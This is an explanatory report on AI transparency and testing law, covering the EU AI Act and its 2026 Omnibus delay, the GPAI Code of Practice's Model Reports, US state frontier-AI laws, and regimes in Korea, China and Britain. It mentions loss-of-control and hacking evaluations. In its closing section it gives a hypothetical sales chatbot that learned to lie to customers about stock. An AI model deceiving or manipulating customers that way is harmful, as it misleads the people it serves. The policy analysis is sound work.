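| Accuracy for specific groups | "When appropriate" | On reasoned request | Only if the public instructions include it |
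| Declaration of conformity | Yes | On request | Yes, if the system is in the public part of the database |
| Full rights impact assessment | Writes it | Yes, the deployer sends it | No |
| Summary of that assessment | Writes it | Yes | Only from public authorities, outside policing and migration |
| Serious incident reports | No right to see them | Yes, the provider sends them | No duty to publish |

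### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

Almost none of these requirements are in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated July 8, 2026, and took effect on July 27, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed the duties for systems in the listed areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

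The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on conformity assessment and registration come later in that chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 71* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the database rules. On a literal reading, the duty to register may therefore already apply, but providers probably have nothing to register until December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rule that determines which systems are high-risk.

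A less visible exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the delay. The Act will apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after the new date. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the regulation, one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If the credit-scoring company sells its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the same system to other banks for years without a technical file, declared accuracy or a public entry. The banks would not have to write impact assessments either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

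The exemption existed before, but the new dates give companies 16 more months to qualify for it in the listed areas. How many companies benefit depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers update AI systems constantly, and the Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a credit model on last year's loans would end the exemption.

The Omnibus also lets "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category, supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form. The original Act already allowed this for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission must write the form, and notified bodies must accept it. How much a simplified file will reveal about testing depends on what the Commission includes in the form.

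Another change affects systems that escape the high-risk rules. A provider may conclude that its system falls in a listed area but poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must still register the system, under Section B of Annex VIII. The Omnibus deleted two items from that section:

- a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers the system not to be high-risk (point 7)
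- the EU countries where the system is on the market or in use (point 9)

The public will still see which of the Act's conditions the provider relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies. This is a loss because these providers have in effect excused themselves from the testing duties, and outsiders can no longer check their reasoning. The European Union says in the recitals that the shorter entry is more proportionate and that the provider must still document its assessment, which national authorities can request.

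The last change affects how equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights get a system's documentation. Under the original Article 77, they could request it directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They now send the request to that authority, which must give them access "without undue delay" and get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can still ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

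This could work better or worse than before. A small equality body gains the backing of an office with stronger powers over a reluctant company, and the two must now help each other. The new wording also no longer limits requests to high-risk systems in the listed areas. But every request now depends on that second office, which may be short of staff, and the Act sets no deadline in days. Under the recitals, these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

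The Omnibus narrows the rules for products. AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, which will get equivalent AI requirements under its own regulation by August 2, 2028. For other products, the Commission can waive individual duties, including those on testing and documentation, where product law already protects people at least as well.

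### The missing standards

The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard could specify how to measure wrongful rejections, how many people to test, and which groups to compare. This would do more than anything in the Act itself to make providers' figures comparable.

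The Omnibus mentions no finished standard for high-risk systems. Its recitals list the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities among the main reasons for the postponement, and describe the substitutes for standards as late too. One substitute is a "common specification", which the European Commission can write if the standards do not arrive or do not adequately address fundamental rights. The other is guidance on applying the high-risk requirements, which the Commission was still preparing when it proposed the Omnibus.

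Without standards, the credit-scoring company has to describe its own solution in the technical file, and an inspector has to decide without an agreed measure whether it is good enough. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. While neither exists, every biometric system needs an outside assessment, so the first standard for these systems could reduce the scrutiny they get.

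### Too much, or too little?

In the Omnibus, the EU's own legislators argue that the Act demands too much, describing the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and noting that most European companies are small. A company with ten employees and one credit-scoring product would need a quality management system covering thirteen listed aspects, a technical file under nine headings, a plan for monitoring the product after sale, and ten years of record-keeping. Much of this work is preparation for an inspection that may never happen. If the cost drives small firms out, banks will have fewer systems to choose from, and the remaining providers will face less pressure to improve.

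The opposite complaint is that the public gets too little for all this effort. The best evidence about a system goes into a file the public can't see. The company decides what counts as a pass and, in most areas, assesses itself. It publishes the figures most likely to reveal discrimination only when it thinks them appropriate. A regulator can see the file but needs a reason to ask for it, and the British data protection office had no such reason in the face-matching case.

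## What must developers of the most capable general-purpose models report?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, unlike most of its rules for high-risk systems. They took effect on August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A year later the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for these models, gained the power to enforce them.

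The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from abilities that only the most advanced models have. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a set of detailed rules for these models, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

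Suppose one of these companies tests whether its new model can break into a simulated office network without human help. The model succeeds in 12 of 200 attempts (6%). Whether anyone outside the company learns this depends on the Act and on a voluntary code the company may have signed.

### What the Act requires by itself

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation of how it tested the model and what it found, and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain. For ordinary models, the list doesn't include evaluation results, even though Article 53 mentions them. For models with systemic risk, the provider must describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results, including its criteria and metrics, and any adversarial testing.

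The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft. It also requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But neither article requires companies to send their test results to the AI Office before release or to publish them, so the AI Office has to request the results. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for companies whose models have systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

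Firms that build products on the model get a shorter document. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the model's intended tasks, size, licence, input formats and training data, but not its test scores. A firm that builds a CV-screening tool could still ask for the scores, because Article 53 entitles it to a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Companies that have accepted the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, another part of the voluntary code, must normally supply any further information the firm needs to gain that understanding within 14 days, subject to trade-secret protections. OpenAI's customers can request documentation through a form, according to its *EU AI Act* help page.

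Article 53 requires providers to publish only one document, a summary of the content they used for training. The summary might interest a novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from pirated books, but it contains nothing about how the model performed.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical file or the document for other firms, unless the models pose systemic risk.

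### What signing the Code does

The duty to send test results without being asked comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under Article 55, but must convince the Commission that their own way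 of meeting them is adequate.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

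The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a presumption that the company complies with the Act. Companies may also rely on the Code only until a standard comes out, so the future of its reporting rules is uncertain. If the standard required less reporting, a company could follow it instead and still be in a stronger legal position than it is now under the Code.

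### What goes into a Model Report

Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must write a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report). Every report must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale hacking; humans losing control of a model; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. Smaller companies may give less detail.

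Measure 7.1 of the safety chapter requires the company to describe how it built the model, how it expects people to use it, and how the versions on sale differ. The company must also set out how it intends the model to behave, including which requests the model should refuse, and provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Readers need this information to interpret the test results, because a model that does not attack a network when asked may be unable to do so or may be following instructions.

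Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state its safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The company must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

As with high-risk systems, the company sets the pass mark. It does this in a separate Safety and Security Framework, which must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its version, shows how much judgement this leaves. A model can reach the second of three hacking tiers by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Whether a 6% success rate on a simulated office network would be enough depends on how well defended the network was and how often an attacker needs to succeed. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment"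 from all the evidence, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

Under Measure 7.3, the company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it ran each evaluation, what the tasks were and how it scored them. It must also compare the model's scores with human scores where those exist. If it ran the network test under five different settings, it could not report only the lowest score.

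It must also describe its elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to bring out a model's full abilities through better prompts, tools or extra training. The Code requires at least as much effort as the relevant attackers could make. If the company gave its model an hour and a few basic tools, but real attackers would give it a week and much better tools, the 6% would greatly understate the danger.

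The company must then attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which let the AI Office see what the model did. Five samples would usually expose a fault that affects half of the attempts, but they could easily miss a rarer one. Suppose that in 20 of 200 attempts, the model failed only because the test software crashed. A random sample of five would include at least one of those crashes about 41% of the time, while a sample of 50 would do so more than 99% of the time. The AI Office's right to ask for more samples is therefore quite important.

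The rest of Measure 7.3 covers safeguards and their limitations, security against theft, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless the company can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Under Measure 7.4, the company must include their reports in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why it chose those evaluators. It must also disclose how much access and time they had. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the disclosure would show if an evaluator had much less.

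Under Measure 7.5, the company reports anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a cheaper training technique or written reasoning that has become harder for people to read. OpenAI has already published such a finding in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

### When the AI Office gets it

Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires it to.

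The company can deliver its report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with the information from Measures 7.2 and 7.5, which includes the justification for releasing the model but not the full evaluation results from Measure 7.3. The AI Office could therefore know why the company thinks its model is safe but not see the 6% for up to three weeks, while the public is already using the model. Even a report delivered on time may arrive on release day, and the Code does not require the company to wait for an answer.

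Measure 7.6 requires a company to revise the report if it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or because someone has invented a better test. If the company is changing the model, it must finish revising the report before releasing the change.

A developer must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Developers who frequently release new flagship models may rarely reach the six-month deadline, but each new flagship needs its own report.

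### What the public gets

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summary of each Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Code does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company decides first. It could argue that a public summary is unnecessary because the AI Office has the full report. But other parts of the Code rely on outside researchers to find risks that the company missed, which they can hardly do without knowing what it tested. Reading "necessary" to include what these researchers need fits the rest of the Code better, and would make a summary nearly always necessary for a new flagship model.

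The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards, and may also protect "sensitive commercial information", which the Code does not define. The first exception clearly covers a working method for getting past the model's refusals. The scope of the second is less clear, since a poor test result could also be commercially sensitive.

| | Full Model Report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
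| Reader | AI Office | Anyone |
| Deadline | Release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | None given |
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and scoring | A high-level description of the risk assessment results |
| Samples of inputs and outputs | At least five per relevant evaluation | Not required |
| External evaluators' reports | Yes, as far as confidentiality allows | Not specifically required |
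| What the company may remove | Only what national security law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

The company with the network test could probably meet this duty by writing that its model "did not reach our second tier for hacking". Readers would not learn that the model broke in 12 times, or how hard the testers tried.

A model that counts as similarly safe or safer needs no public summary. To qualify, it must score no higher than an earlier model on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and the company must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. But the company makes the comparison itself and sends its justification only to the AI Office.

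The public may learn more from independent researchers. After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company can't normally delay publishing the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A researcher could repeat the network test and publish the success rate even if the company had left it out. The company still writes the criteria for choosing these evaluators, although it must publish those criteria.

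### How OpenAI's documents compare

OpenAI says it records its risk assessments in a Model Report and also publishes details in system cards or other documents when a model launches. The GPT-6 Astra card includes the kind of detail that the Code requires only in the full report, not in the public summary. For example, it explains how OpenAI scored one of its jailbreak tests and has a public change log.

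OpenAI's public framework, which OpenAI released on May 28, 2026, is less demanding than the Code in several places.

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the probability and severity of harm | For every systemic risk the company identifies | For three of the four listed risks; its approach to harmful manipulation is at an early stage |
| Independent evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek input from them |
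| Every six months | Send an updated report, unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| When the model counts as unchanged | Its capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Its capabilities have not "materially" changed |

The difference in the last row can affect whether a new report is required. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its tools and access allow it to do. If a model became more likely to deceive its users without becoming more capable, the Code would require a new report at the six-month mark. OpenAI's wording might not, unless the change was serious enough to undermine the original justification.

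The framework also covers only the four listed risks. The Code requires signatories to consider others, such as discrimination and harm to public mental health, although they may conclude that none of these is systemic.

The framework is a summary, though, and OpenAI must give the AI Office an unredacted version, which could be stricter. OpenAI may also do more in practice than the framework promises. For example, it brought in outside testers for GPT-6 Astra.

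### What has changed since the Code

Much of what the Code requires has precedents in what developers were already doing. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected passages from leading companies' public documents that bore on each safety measure in the Code's third draft. These passages are useful evidence of what companies said they did but weaker evidence of what they did, and the Code's final text came later. OpenAI, for example, says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it has had a framework for serious risks since 2023 and has published system cards with major releases for years.

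The biggest change is that a regulator now gets a report too. When system cards were entirely voluntary, a developer could leave out any result it disliked, and nobody outside the company had a right to see what was omitted. Signatories have now promised the AI Office, but not the public, all the relevant results, with random samples.

Some critics think that even the AI Office will learn too little. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that safety depends on decisions such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels companies to disclose them as decisions. This describes the public summaries well but overstates the problem with the reports to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires signatories to explain how they decided to release a model, and Measure 10.1 requires them to record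 their "key decisions" in assessing risk and show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office would still have to know which decisions to ask about, and companies that did not sign, such as Meta, have not agreed to keep that record.

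## What do laws outside the EU require developers to publish?

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but California requires companies above a certain size to report. It asks for less detail than the Code does, but the report is public, and no regulator receives a fuller version. New York and Illinois have passed laws closely modeled on California's, which apply from January 1, 2027. Other governments, including China's, ask for test results but don't make them public.

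### What California requires at release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general model using more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

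Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains basic product information rather than test results, including the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its own safety framework. It can include these in a system card, so a company that already publishes one may have little to add.

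The Act requires a summary of the results but does not define how detailed the summary must be. The company whose model broke into a simulated office network in 12 of 200 attempts would clearly comply if it reported the 6% success rate in its card. It may well also comply if it reported only that the model's hacking ability stayed below the company's threshold. The Act encourages developers to match the industry's best practice but does not require it.

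The rule on outside evaluators is also light. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none, although that might be embarrassing. The EU Code requires outside evaluators in most cases.

California makes the pass mark public by requiring large developers to publish, and follow, a framework describing how they set their risk thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers can therefore find out that a company loosened its threshold just before a release, though perhaps not until a few weeks afterwards.

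California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what this kind of reporting could cover. The model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects thousands of women does not qualify, because the harm builds up one applicant at a time. Nor does a chatbot that gradually talks many people into bad decisions. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in every EU Model Report, but it is not on California's list.

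### Redactions, false statements and unreleased models

A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

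A visible redaction is useful because a journalist can ask about it. But a company can also leave a result out of a summary without redacting anything. If the card never mentions the network test, readers can't tell from the card that a result is missing.

Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large ones may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. These bans are not limited to the transparency report, so they should also cover a launch announcement or an interview. A company that announced "our model cannot break into office networks" after the model had broken into them 12 times in testing would have to show that the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Omitting the break-ins from the model card would probably be misleading only if the rest of the card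 implied that testers had found nothing.

Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine for breaching their duties. The Act's whistleblower protections may matter more, because employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general and are the people most likely to know about a test that the company left out.

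The public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. If a large developer uses a model only internally, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for a year without the public learning anything about its tests.

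### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original article with one very close to SB 53, with the same thresholds, summaries, grounds for redaction and ban on false statements. It removes the duty to keep repeatable records and the bar on release.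 The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The main difference from California is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the Act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could perhaps use this power to require success rates instead of loose summaries without a new law. DWT notes that California's agency has no such broad power. The New York office is still small. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

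New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require an independent audit of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer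 must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit covers compliance with the Act, not the safety of the model. An auditor would check whether the company ran the network test as it had promised in its framework and summarised it honestly, but would not have to rerun it. This is still an improvement on California, where nobody outside the company has to compare the summary with the underlying results. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have no auditing experience.

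California has since taken a similar step. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for third-party safety assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. These laws organise the supply of auditors, whereas Illinois requires developers to use one.

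### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

None of these three laws would affect the company selling a credit-scoring system to a bank, but Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have. It required developers to document how they had evaluated a high-risk system for performance and discrimination, and to give that documentation to deployers, who had to assess the system's impact every year.

Colorado's original AI law never took effect. xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the company's side on April 24, 2026. LawFuel (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt to have a court strike down a state AI law. Three days later a judge froze enforcement, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

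Colorado's new AI law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law keeps the duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping but drops the annual impact assessments and the general duty of care. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

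A woman whom the bank rejects still has rights in her own case, but the annual assessment was the part most likely to make a bank notice that its system misjudges women more often than men. In the United States, laws require companies to publish comparisons between groups only at the city level, in New York, where employers must publish bias audits of hiring tools.

### Can Washington override the states?

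President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration can sue, as it did in Colorado, but it must persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In late November 2026, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase these laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

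Congress could displace state AI laws, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* The most relevant proposal is a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

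A bill like that would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, but still allow laws about how a bank or employer uses AI. Whether the public would be worse off depends on the federal disclosure rules, because one national report with success rates would be more useful than three state reports without them.

### Is a compulsory report compelled speech?

Companies can also attack reporting laws under the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. The leading case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the federal appeals court for California and other western states, the Ninth Circuit, decided in September 2024. (Rob Bonta is California's attorney general, so his name appears in many of these cases.)

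A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. California argued that it only wanted transparency, but the court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take a public position on contested political judgements, such as whether a particular post counts as hate speech. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, and the court found that the reporting rules probably would not. California later agreed not to enforce them.

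Another Ninth Circuit decision from the previous month, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, is closer to AI testing. It concerned a law that required online businesses to assess and report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court treated these reports as compelled opinion too, even though they went to the government, not the public.

Defenders of disclosure laws rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as long as the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome. Food labels are an example. The trial judge in *X Corp.* had used this lighter test and sided with California.

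The first big test for AI is xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional (Mondaq, *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026).

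xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief on July 22 in support of the disclosure law, which it describes in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It is notable that a group devoted to free speech took the state's side. The Institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a ruling before the end of the year.

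The case is about training data, but the level of review the court chooses could also affect laws on test results. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the drafting of such laws matters more than many policymakers assume. "The model broke in 12 times out of 200" and a 9% error rate for women are both facts about a product. "The remaining risk is acceptable" is an opinion, though SB 53 lets the company judge this by its own thresholds, which makes it less like the social media law. A duty to report how often a chatbot spreads disinformation would be much more open to legal challenge, because the company would have to decide what counts as disinformation. Legislators who want reports on manipulation would be safer asking for measured effects, such as how many participants changed their minds in an experiment, than asking for a verdict on whether the model is manipulative.

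### South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations must identify, assess and reduce the risks, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the public does not get them. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in areas such as hiring and loans, must post the main points of their plans for managing risk and protecting users, which describe the process but not the error rates. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). A company that fails to submit its results can be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct this, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

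China comes closest to an approval system. Companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion must file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with a self-assessment. The agency publishes a register with short descriptions, but not the self-assessments. Public chatbots also need a security assessment, for which the government sets the pass marks. Under technical requirements from 2024, testers ask the model 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. EU and American laws do not set fixed thresholds like these. But "acceptable" includes politically acceptable, so the test partly measures censorship, and outsiders cannot separate this from safety because they cannot see the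 results.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to the government's own tools. Central departments, and public bodies that deal directly with the public, must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts with them. Each record, posted on the government's website, has sections on the tool's purpose, data and risks, and a field for the model's performance. But the duty comes from government policy, not statute, so there is no fine for a vague performance entry. It also does not bind police forces, including those that used the biased face-matching software.

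| Regime | Who must report | Process or outcome | Public or regulator | Independent check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; only large ones report on tests | Both, in summary | Public; regulator only for internal use | Optional, but large developers must state its extent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Both, in summary | Public; regulator only for internal use | Optional, but large developers must state its extent | $1 million, then $3 million |
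| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Both, in summary | Public; regulator only for internal use; both get the redacted audit | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions | Mostly process | Mainly the consumers affected | None | $20,000 per violation |
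| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models; providers of high-impact AI | Both for the largest models; process for high-impact AI | Ministry for the largest models; public for high-impact AI | Optional | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China, filing and security assessment | Services that can influence public opinion | Both, with fixed pass marks for chatbots | Regulator; the public sees a short description | Optional; companies may test themselves | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) under the filing rules, and suspension |
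| Britain, Recording Standard | Central government bodies | Both, but mostly process | Public | Optional | None |

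## How does the law treat AI that manipulates people?

The EU AI Act lets companies sell credit-scoring and hiring systems if they test them and document the results, but it bans harmful manipulative AI. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI that causes significant harm through manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that causes significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

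The Act defines almost none of the terms in these bans. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the fullest explanation, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

Suppose a developer trained an online shop's AI chat assistant to increase sales. The assistant has learned to tell hesitant customers that the shop has only two of its €40 lamps left, when the warehouse holds 400.

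### The elements of the ban

The first element is the technique. Article 5(1)(a) covers three kinds:

- Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing, for example with images that flash by too quickly to register.
- Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to undermine free choice, often by exploiting a bias or weakness. An example is background sound that makes users anxious.
- Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

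The claim about the lamps is deceptive. The European Commission reads the ban as covering systems that learn to deceive because it improves their performance, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the company told the assistant to lie. But a chatbot that merely gets a fact wrong may fall outside the ban, especially if its provider warned users about errors and built in safeguards. The developer would probably argue that its assistant misread the stock list.

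Next, the technique must have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The effect need not have happened yet if the system is likely to produce it.

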